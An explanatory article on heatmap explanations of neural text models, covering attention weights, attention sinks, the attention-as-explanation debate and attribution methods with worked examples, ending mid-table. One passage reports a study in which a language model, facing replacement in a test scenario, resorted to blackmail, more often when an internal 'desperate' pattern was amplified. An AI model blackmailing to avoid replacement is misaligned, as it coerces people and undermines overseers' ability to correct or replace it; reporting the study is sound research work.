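# Heatmap Explanations of Neural Text Models and the Problem of Cherry-Picked Examples

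## What a text heatmap shows and what it is used to claim

A text heatmap colours each word of a passage according to a number. The number usually represents how important the word was to the output of a neural network, a program that learned its task from examples. Researchers print heatmaps to make these programs easier to understand, because nobody can directly read the millions or billions of numerical settings inside them. A paper has room for only a handful of heatmaps, from which readers have to judge how the network treats the thousands of passages left out.

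*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a typical text heatmap. The text is a film review by someone who was wondering fifteen minutes in whether to leave the theatre or go to sleep, and who finally called the film "a waste of time". A model performed sentiment classification on the review, scoring it from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and gave it 0.01. The colour of each word shows how much weight the model gave it when condensing the review into a single score, and "waste" stands out. Most people who look at the figure will feel that they know why the model called the review negative.

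### The numbers behind the colours

A text model processes a passage as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the passage into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, which are stages of arithmetic that recompute each token's list, often using information from the other tokens. The final output can be a single number for a sentiment classifier. For a model that writes text, it is a probability for every token that could come next.

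Some heatmaps colour the tokens by attention weight, a number the model uses in its own computation. At certain points the model mixes information from several tokens, and a token's attention weight is its share of the mix. The shares add up to 1, so one word can gain colour only if others lose it. The model in the film-review figure does this once per review. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, do it many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel, each with its own weights, and every head gives a different heatmap of the same sentence.

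Other heatmaps colour the tokens by attribution score. A separate method examines the finished model from outside, for instance by removing a word and recording how much the output changes, and gives each token a number for its contribution to that output. Unlike an attention weight, an attribution score can be negative. The documentation of SHAP, a software package for computing such scores, contains a second, lukewarm film review. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, the word "entertaining" has a score of 0.085 and "interesting" 0.115, while "but" has −0.114 and "nothing" −0.111. According to SHAP's guide to its text plots, red marks words that push the output up, towards a positive review, and blue marks words that push it down. Some scores are harder to make sense of, such as the 0.076 for "by", which is nearly as high as the score for "entertaining".

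Attention weights and attribution scores can rank the words of the same sentence differently. For the "waste of time" review, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and by a gradient-based attribution score, which measures the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. The rank correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A heatmap of that review drawn from the gradient scores would have looked rather different, and "waste" might have stood out less.

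### Three claims that one figure may have to support

An author who prints the "waste" heatmap may want to claim that this word mattered for this output (the output claim), or that the model generally works this way, picking out loaded words and judging by them (the model claim). In a paper that introduces a new way of colouring words, the point is often that the explanation method is good (the method claim). The same figure provides different evidence for each claim.

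The output claim concerns one verdict on one review, so a heatmap of that review matches the claim's scope. The claim may still be wrong, but one can test it on the same review, for example by deleting "waste" and running the model again. In a more elaborate test, Jain and Wallace left the rest of the model unchanged and searched for a different set of attention weights that would give the same answer. They found one in which "was" stands out instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the verdict. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

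Wiegreffe and Pinter objected, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), that this procedure detaches the attention weights from the parts of the model that compute them. In a trained model those parts determine the weights, and this model would not have produced the rival heatmap by itself. That seems a fair objection to the broad conclusion in the earlier paper's title. But the verdict on this review still did not depend on "waste" having the weight it had, which is enough to doubt the output claim.

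The model claim, by contrast, covers all the reviews the model might meet, and one heatmap is only one observation. It shows that the pattern occurs at least once, but a pattern that occurs in one review out of twenty can supply a good figure just as easily as one that occurs in nineteen. Even a single review can contain evidence against a generalisation. In the SHAP example, someone who saw −0.114 on the word "but" might conclude that the model treats "but" as a sign of a bad review. In the next sentence, the reviewer calls a plot device "clever but hardly profound", and the tool doesn't score "but" separately there. It scores the four tokens "which is clever but" as a group, at 0.009, which is practically zero.

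One heatmap is even weaker evidence for the method claim. Checking whether a method colours the right words requires knowing which words the model used, which is what the method is meant to find out. So readers instead judge whether the coloured words make sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard account of why this does not work. They distinguish faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model computed, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The "waste" heatmap is highly plausible, but the two 2019 papers disagree about its faithfulness, and looking at the figure will not settle the disagreement.

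Jacovi and Goldberg add a thought experiment in which a heatmap tool has one of the two properties and entirely lacks the other. The tool colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because the correct answers come with nicer-looking heatmaps. The tool would therefore succeed in a user study, even though its colours, by construction, carry no information about which words the model used.

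*LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports explanation experiments that failed. The attention maps kept their sensible-looking linguistic structure even when the experimenters perturbed the setup, so this structure did not prove that the maps explained anything.

A single example is also weak evidence about a method because the same method can do well in one setting and badly in another. Jain and Wallace found that the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores averaged 0.37 across a dataset of film reviews. Across a dataset of newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, with a much simpler one that ignores word order, the averages rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Agreement with gradient scores is not the same as faithfulness, but this much variation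 across data and models should make readers wary of judging attention in general from one example or one dataset.

A single heatmap can neither validate nor discredit an explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize a series of papers that refute explanation methods by counter-example. They point out that every explanation simplifies the model it explains, so every method will fail on some inputs. They would rather have researchers ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and even for which kinds of input.

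A showcased example is an input whose heatmap appears in a paper or a demonstration. Cherry-picking means choosing what to show, deliberately or not, because of how well it supports the claim. The choice hardly matters for a pure output claim, such as that "waste" mattered in this review, because the reason for showing the example doesn't affect whether the claim is true. But the choice can mislead when the figure is used to support a claim about the model or the method.

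### Where the figure came from

Attention heatmaps date back to the introduction of attention in machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a system that translates English into French and computes a new set of weights over the English words for each French word it produces. The paper plots these weights as a grid, with the English sentence along one side and the French along the other. Each cell's shade shows the weight for one pair of words, from black for 0 to white for 1. The bright cells form a diagonal that breaks where the word order of the two languages differs. In the best-known example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the bright cells for that phrase run in the opposite direction.

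The paper shows four such grids, and the caption explains where the sentences came from. Three were drawn at random from the test sentences that had between 10 and 20 words and contained no word outside the model's vocabulary. Readers can weigh this sampling rule, which favours easier sentences. On a standard measure of translation quality, the model scored 26.75 on all 3,003 test sentences and 34.16 on those without unknown words, though for the higher figure Bahdanau and colleagues also barred the model from answering with its marker for an unknown word.

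The caption describes the remaining sentence only as "an arbitrary sentence", which leaves unclear how it was chosen. This sentence contains the phrase "European Economic Area", which the paper's discussion uses to show how the model handles a change of word order. The discussion also takes an example from one of the random sentences, the translation of "the man" as "l'homme". Still, the prettiest pattern in the figure comes from the only sentence with no stated selection rule.

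The paper concluded from the grids that the alignments "agree well with our intuition", which today would be called a finding about plausibility. This did no great harm, because scores on the full test set supported the paper's main claim that the system translated better than its predecessor.

Coloured running text, as opposed to a grid, became widely known a year later. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. They then picked single memory cells and coloured each character of a passage by the cell's value at that character, from red at −1 to blue at +1. This value, called an activation, gives the state of one part of the model at each character. It is not an attention weight or an attribution score, and it does not show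 how that part affects the output.

One striking cell started each line at a high value and declined steadily until the line ended, like a counter. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for some 230 characters, although the training procedure could directly pick up dependencies of at most 100 characters. The caption introduces the cells as "several examples of cells with interpretable activations", so readers could tell that they were chosen because they were interpretable.

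Whether that is a fault depends on the claim. Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether such cells exist in a network trained on real text, and a well-chosen example is good evidence that they do. But their introduction also describes cells that "robustly identify" quotes and brackets. "Robustly" implies that the cells behave this way on all the text the network might process, and a few coloured passages are weak evidence for that.

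### Text heatmaps in 2025 and 2026

The figure has since become common. *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022) lists colouring important words among the usual ways designers explain their models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still treats highlighted words as one of the main forms of explanation, alongside explanations in plain sentences. Making a heatmap takes a few lines of code. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software library with ten attribution methods and a public gallery of ready-made heatmaps, including one for a film-review classifier. In the paper's demonstration, an emotion-recognition model labels the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, and the strongest colour falls on "thrilled".

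Poché and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a heatmap doesn't help. A developer has an emotion classifier that keeps making mistakes, even though its heatmaps look plausible. The emotion labels were numbered differently in different data files, a fault that no heatmap of the words in a sentence would have revealed.

Even the output claim must be stated more carefully when a model writes text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to translate "The dog is black" and answers "Le chien est noir". If every token before "noir" may receive a score, the heatmap for "noir" mainly highlights "Le chien est", which the model has just written, because those words greatly narrow down what can follow. If only the words of the request may receive a score, it mainly highlights "black". Explaining the whole French sentence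 at once gives a third heatmap, although the model, the request and the attribution method are the same in all three cases.

The difference extends beyond one sentence. Across 120 questions from a public dataset, Nguyen found that when all tokens were eligible for attribution, 29% of the total went to the model's own generated words and 25% to the question. A reader who assumed such a heatmap showed what mattered in the question would misread it. The claim "this word mattered for this output" is therefore incomplete until the author specifies the output and which words were eligible.

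Activation heatmaps like those of 2015 are also still used, now on far larger models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with particular emotion words and coloured each token in a conversation by how strongly each pattern was present, with red for more and blue for less. In one conversation, a user asks about a contract but forgets to attach it. The "surprised" pattern is faint during the request and jumps when the model's reasoning reaches the missing file.

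From this, Sofroniew and colleagues infer that the pattern "might" respond broadly to violated expectations. This is a claim about the model, and the hedge is appropriate because the conversation came from the fifty that ranked highest for the pattern. They tested their central claim, that these patterns influence what the model does, by changing the patterns and counting the results, not by relying on coloured text. In a test scenario where the model could resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time without intervention and 72% of the time when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern.

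## How attention weights become a heatmap

Software draws an attention heatmap by copying numbers the model has already computed, so no estimation is involved. How those numbers relate to the model's output is much less clear, and most of the difficulty is visible in the arithmetic.

### The computation in one attention head

Today's language models use an attention formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. An attention head takes each token's list of numbers, called a vector, and multiplies it by three tables of learned numbers. This produces three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and the values hold the content that the head passes on. To update one token, the head goes through three steps:

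1. It compares the token's query with the key of every token it can draw on. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries. The result is a score.
2. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The weights are therefore all positive and add up to 1.
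3. It multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds up the results.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole computation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

An attention heatmap colours the tokens by the weights from step 2. The value vectors aren't used until step 3, so they don't affect the colours.

Suppose a head is updating the last token of the phrase "Honestly dull second half", and the scores for the four tokens are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. On the heatmap, "Honestly" would be dark, "dull" fairly pale and the other two words almost white.

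Now suppose that the four value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2, 1 and 1. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Multiplying weight by length gives the size of what each token adds to the result:

| Token | Score | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 2 | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| dull | 1 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.45 |
| second | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
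| half | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

"Dull" contributes about seven times as much as "Honestly", which contributes least of all. The heatmap still marks "Honestly".

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues looked for this effect in BERT, a widely studied transformer from Google. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and measured the length of each value vector after the head's last multiplication. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, so the example above is extreme for most words, but in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

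The mismatch was also systematic for certain tokens. BERT's software places a separator, a marker with no meaning, after each paragraph. The more weight a head gave to a separator, the shorter the separator's vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, while attention weights were hardly related to word frequency. So BERT reduces the influence of common words in a way that a heatmap of weights cannot show.

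Colouring each token by its attention weight times the length of its vector is an easy improvement. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues obtained cleaner word alignments this way than from the weights alone, improving on the grids that Bahdanau and colleagues printed in 2014. This measure still covers only one head. Two long vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel out, and later layers may make little use of the head's output.

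### From one set of weights to thousands

The recurrent network behind the "waste of time" heatmap has only one attention layer. The network reads the review in both directions and builds a vector, called a state, at each word. A small scoring function gives each state a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the model classifies the weighted sum of the states. Each word gets one weight, so there is only one heatmap to print.

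Even in this simple case the colours are slightly misplaced. The weight belongs to the network's state at "waste", which already includes information from the surrounding words. The state at "was" may also contain a good deal of information about "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing explained why attention agreed so poorly with other measures of importance in recurrent networks. It might also explain how the model could make the same prediction with the weight moved to "was".

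In a transformer every token has its own query, so each head produces a grid of weights, with one row for each token it updates. BERT-base, the version most studies use, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. A 128-token passage therefore produces 16,384 weights per head and about 2.4 million in total. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 language model, which has 405 billion parameters, has 16,128 heads in 126 layers.

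To colour one sentence, an author has to choose a row of the grid. For a model that writes text, this is often the last token's row, because the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector. The author must also decide how to handle the heads and layers, and there are three common options.

One way to make a heatmap is to show the weights of a single head. Some heads have a recognisable function. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a head in BERT's eighth layer in which the object of a verb puts most of its weight on that verb. A single-head heatmap accurately records one small part of the computation, but choosing one head from 144 or 16,128 leaves a lot of room for cherry-picking.

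Another option is to average the weights over all heads. This avoids having to choose a head, but it blends heads that have different functions. It also counts a head that contributes almost nothing to the output as much as one that contributes a lot.

The last option is attention rollout, which tries to trace the weights back through the layers to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, start from the average over heads in each layer. They then allow for the fact that a layer adds its result to a token's existing vector and does not replace it. To represent this, they give half of the total to the token itself:

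A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W is the layer's averaged grid of weights, and I is the identity matrix, a grid with 1 where a token meets itself and 0 everywhere else. The rollout is the product of these adjusted grids over all L layers:

Rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The multiplication adds up all the paths along which information could have travelled from an input token to a token in the last layer. For example, when a two-layer model reads "dull film", "dull" comes first and can attend only to itself. In layer 1, the attention weights for "film" are 0.8 on "dull" and 0.2 on itself, which the adjustment turns into 0.4 and 0.6. In layer 2, they are 0.1 on "dull" and 0.9 on itself, which become 0.05 and 0.95. The rollout from "film" to "dull" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43. A heatmap of layer 2 alone would show 0.1, because it omits the attention from "film" to "dull" in layer 1.

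Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, rollout correlated much more strongly with the effect of blanking out each word than raw attention did (a rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.29). Rollout did not have this advantage on a sentiment classifier built from a standard pretrained model, where both methods' correlations with gradient scores were close to 0.1.

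That is perhaps unsurprising, because the formula contains no value vectors, fixes the split between old and new information at one half, and leaves out the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that newer techniques for language models add these blocks to the calculation. Rollout also does not depend on which output is being explained, so the map would be the same for "positive" and "negative".

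In models that write text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first few tokens feed into everything that follows and rollout favours them. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias because their own tests used a model without that restriction. *AtMan* (2023) later adapted rollout to a text-writing model and scored it on a question-answering dataset by mean average precision, which measures how well the highlighted tokens match the ones that should be highlighted. Rollout scored 23.1, and the paper's own method scored 73.7.

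Some recent users of rollout make narrower claims about what it shows. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to transformers that predict a number, uses "information flow" to mean only the flow within the rollout calculation, not the exact changes in the model's internal vectors.

### Attention sinks

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to what the head computes. Trained models tend to put the surplus weight on a token with little content, which researchers call an attention sink.

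Clark and colleagues saw this in BERT before the name existed. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. An even spread would have given the two separators in a passage about 1/64 of the attention in total. In the head that links objects to their verbs, most of the attention from words other than nouns went to a separator. A gradient test indicated that changing the weight on separators would barely affect BERT's output. Clark and colleagues concluded that this attention might work as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. The short separator vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured a year later explain how a head can give a token a large weight and still take almost nothing from it.

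In language models that write text, the sink is usually the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight was above 0.3. By that standard, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had one. The figure was still 91% when they fed the model random tokens, so the sink depends little on the meaning of the text. The first token's value vectors were also much shorter than those of other tokens. "Honestly" in the worked example, with its large weight and tiny value vector, is therefore much like the first token in a real model.

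Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a stricter threshold of 0.8. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads passed it in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. In the largest model, the first token is a marker that opens the text, so a heatmap averaged over all heads would put more than 60% of the weight on that marker (0.78 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62), even if the remaining heads put none there.

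Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep the tokens' vectors from blending into one another over many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model's internal vectors without the opening marker. They also describe a head in Gemma that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the opening marker otherwise.

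Deleting the marker from the input to remove the sink from a heatmap can break the model that the heatmap is meant to explain. Barbero and colleagues trained a small language model with the marker always in first place. Deleting the marker reduced the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero, but it also raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

Leaving the sink out of the heatmap is safer, and Clark and colleagues did so in one of their figures, with a note in the caption. But rescaling the remaining weights afterwards is misleading. If a head gives 0.80 to the sink and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 to three words, rescaling turns the last three weights into 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The reader then sees one word receiving half of all the attention, even though the head was nearly idle.

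Later work has made the sink look more complicated. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the sink in Llama 2 7B starts at around layer 2, where the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that in some models other tokens become sinks partway through the layers, in one case after behaving normally up to layer 22. Hiding the first token would not remove these later sinks. There is also some doubt that sinks are empty, since *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites a recent analysis arguing that the sink holds structured, global information that affects what the model writes.

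Good models can avoid sinks, though. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate after each head that scales its output by numbers between 0 and 1, so the model can directly reduce the output of a head with nothing to contribute. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better. Heatmaps of such a model would look far more sensible, but they wouldn't show the gate's effect. A head's attention weights still add up to 1 when its gate is nearly closed, so its heatmap can be as vivid as any other even when the head has almost no effect on the output.

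### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention heatmaps took place in 2019 and 2020 and mostly concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace started it by applying the two tests from the "waste" example, shuffling the weights and searching for rival weights, to datasets for classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The rival weights were allowed to change a classifier's output by at most 0.01, yet their difference from the original weights was often close to 0.69, the maximum on the measure used.

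In one task, however, changing the attention weights did change the output when the model judged from a hospital discharge summary that the patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few highly indicative words. They also acknowledged that an input may have several valid explanations, and that the model's attention mechanism might be very unlikely to produce the weights they had found.

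In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that go into the attention layer by importance. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and ran the final classification step again. This usually affected the output more than removing a randomly chosen weight, which supports using attention as a ranking. Yet in the vast majority of cases the model's decision stayed the same, even in models that spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences.

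Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, in order of attention weight, until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance well, a few removals should be enough. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking the items by gradient instead required fewer removals for more than half of the test inputs. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the mixing is a large part of the problem. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

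Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the rival weights did not come from a trained model, and they proposed four tests of their own.

The simplest test was to train the classifier with equal weights on all words. On news articles, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. A task where learned weights help so little can't show much about attention either way. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The gap was larger on the diabetes task, where the model scored 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned ones. They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On the diabetes task, the weights varied a lot for patients without the diagnosis, which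 makes the rival weights for those patients less remarkable.

They also used the learned weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.753 with the weights from the recurrent network. The recurrent network's weights clearly contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this does not establish that the network itself relied on those words, as faithfulness requires.

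In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed their own objection to the earlier search by training an entire rival model to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. This partly succeeded. On film reviews the rival was as accurate as the original (0.906 against 0.902), and its weights differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. But when they gave the simple model weights from a rival trained to differ more strongly, it scored 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.905 for the original weights. They concluded that rival heatmaps exist but are less extreme and less useful than Jain and Wallace's results suggested. They also accepted the finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance. The two sides disagreed mainly about what an explanation has to do, and less about the facts.

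In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) thought researchers were debating the wrong tool. They pointed out that most papers aim to tell a model developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Attribution methods exist for that purpose and typically take in the whole computation from input words to output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle. Convenience is a poor reason to use attention, they argued, because a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the model. They added that researchers who judge attention by comparing it with gradients could simply use the gradients.

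This seems right for the output claim, that a certain word mattered for a certain output. It doesn't make attribution methods faithful, and Bastings and Filippova say that some of them are unreliable. They also accept studying attention to learn what the heads do, which is a different question from which words mattered. They note that replacing the learned weights with equal ones makes machine translation much worse, which is a reason not to generalise from text classification.

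### Attention in large language models

Few people still build the models that the 2019 and 2020 papers tested. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original studies dealt largely with classifiers, and the 2025 survey of explainable AI describes attempts to settle the debate as inconclusive. For large language models, attention sinks are a more basic reason for caution than anything in that debate, because in many heads most of the weight goes to a token that explains nothing about the answer.

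The remaining weight can be uninformative too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a language model sometimes obeys a prompt that forbids a particular word and sometimes uses the word anyway. In the cases where the model was most strongly drawn to the forbidden word, a heatmap of the instruction would look nearly the same for failures and successes. "Do not" received 0.006 of the attention in both, and the mention of the forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes.

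The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal because they show where a head draws information from but not what the model then does with it. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads may well have behaved differently in the failures. But the averaged heatmap looks the same whether the model obeys or disobeys, so it doesn't explain why the model disobeyed.

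## How attribution methods score each word

Attribution methods, unlike attention weights, score each word by its effect on the model's output. The methods define "effect" in different ways, so the same word can be red in one method's heatmap and blue in another's.

A two-word phrase is enough to demonstrate this. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not good" a score of −1, where positive numbers mean praise. Someone then hides one or both words and runs the model again:

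| Words the model sees | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1 |

These four numbers completely describe the model's behavior on the phrase when each word is either present or absent, but they don't determine how much of the −1 to attribute to each word.

### Removing words

The simplest method is leave-one-out deletion, which removes one word and records the change:

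score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the model's output and x is the full text. Without "not" the output is +2, so "not" scores −1 − 2 = −3. Without "good" the output is −0.5, so "good" scores −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. In SHAP's colours both words would be blue, with "not" much darker. The scores add up to −3.5, well below the output of −1, because each score includes the full effect of combining the two words.

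Leave-one-out scores words too low when another word in the text has a similar effect on the model's output. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy model that returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains only "good", and 0 if it contains neither. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", leave-one-out gives "nice" 0.1 and "good" 0, although the model's output of 0.7 depends entirely on these two words.

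Li, Monroe and Jurafsky proposed erasure as a general tool for text models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They erased words, phrases, single entries of word vectors, and units inside the network. Their score for each erased item, which the survey *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) writes out as a formula, is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, averaged over a whole corpus. A heatmap of one sentence leaves out the averaging.

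Shapley values, which come from game theory, were designed to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Applied to text, they add the words one at a time, record how much each addition changes the output, and average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of words that excludes word i. The text has d words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's output when its input contains only those words. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the d words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

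The words in "not good" can be added in only two orders. Adding "good" first raises the output by 2, and adding it after "not" lowers the output by 0.5, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.75. Adding "not" first lowers the output by 0.5, and adding it after "good" lowers the output by 3, so its value is −1.75. The two values add up to −1, the full change in output from the empty phrase to "not good", and this property is called completeness.

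"Good" is now red, although the model is the same. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of "good" next to "not", where it slightly lowers the output. The Shapley value also includes the effect "good" would have alone, even though it never appears alone in this phrase.

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of words. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets and a 30-word sentence about a billion, so software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

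### Fitting a simple model

LIME also hides words, but it then fits a simple formula to the results. The formula gives each word a fixed number of points and adds up the points of the words that are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the task as finding the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Each z is a version of the text with some words hidden. The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula simple. The points in the fitted formula are the attribution scores.

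The weights can change a word's score from positive to negative, and so change its colour in the heatmap, but few figure captions mention them. If all four versions of "not good" count equally and there is no penalty, "good" gets +0.75 and "not" gets −1.75, the same as their Shapley values. If a version with one word hidden instead counts a tenth as much as the full phrase, and the empty version a hundredth as much, "good" gets −0.27 and "not" gets −2.77. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, is this same regression with a particular choice of weights.

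### Following the gradient

Gradient methods don't remove anything and rely on the rate at which the output changes with a word's vector. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the absolute value of this rate for each of the 60 entries in a word's vector and drew a grid with one row per word. To colour a whole word, one has to combine the entries. A common way is gradient times input:

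score of word i = Σₖ eᵢₖ × ∂f/∂eᵢₖ

Here eᵢₖ is entry k of the word's vector. Unlike an absolute value, this score can be negative.

One of Li and colleagues' grids was misleading. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had high gradients only in the second half, as if "I hate the movie" had not affected the output. But the network classified the full sentence as very negative and the second half alone as positive, with high confidence, so the first half must have affected the result. Li and colleagues concluded that gradients only roughly approximate what each word contributes.

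One reason is saturation, where a word has already had its full effect, so a small change no longer matters. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with the function 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but at x = 1 the slope is only 0.034, so a gradient score would make the input look almost irrelevant.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by measuring the gradient all the way from a neutral starting point, the baseline x′, to the real input x:

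IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. Software replaces the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps. In the saturation example, the result is the full 0.993.

To apply gradients to "not good", let g and n measure how present "good" and "not" are, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The formula f = 2g − 0.5n − 2.5gn reproduces the four outputs. When both words are fully present, the slopes are −0.5 for "good" and −3 for "not", which match the leave-one-out scores. If g and n rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for "good" falls steadily from 2 to −0.5, so its integrated gradient, the average slope, is +0.75, which matches its Shapley value. These matches are exact because the formula is simple, and a real network would not produce them.

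### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the words. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j, calculated as i's activation times the strength of their connection. The inner sum adds the contributions of all units k that feed into j. Some variants add a small constant to avoid dividing by almost zero, or favour positive contributions. A later extension for transformers defines how relevance passes through attention and feed-forward blocks.

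Suppose the sentiment model is a tiny network in which "good" directly adds 2, "not" directly subtracts 0.5, and an internal unit subtracts 2.5 when both words are present. The words contribute equally to that unit, so a rule that divides its effect between them assigns −1.25 to each, for totals of +0.75 for "good" and −1.75 for "not". The unit also has a built-in threshold of −1, which keeps it off when only one word is present. If the rule counts the threshold as a contributor, it assigns −2.5 to each word and +2.5 to the threshold, and the totals become −0.5 for "good" and −3 for "not".

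| Method | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −3 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3 | −0.5 |
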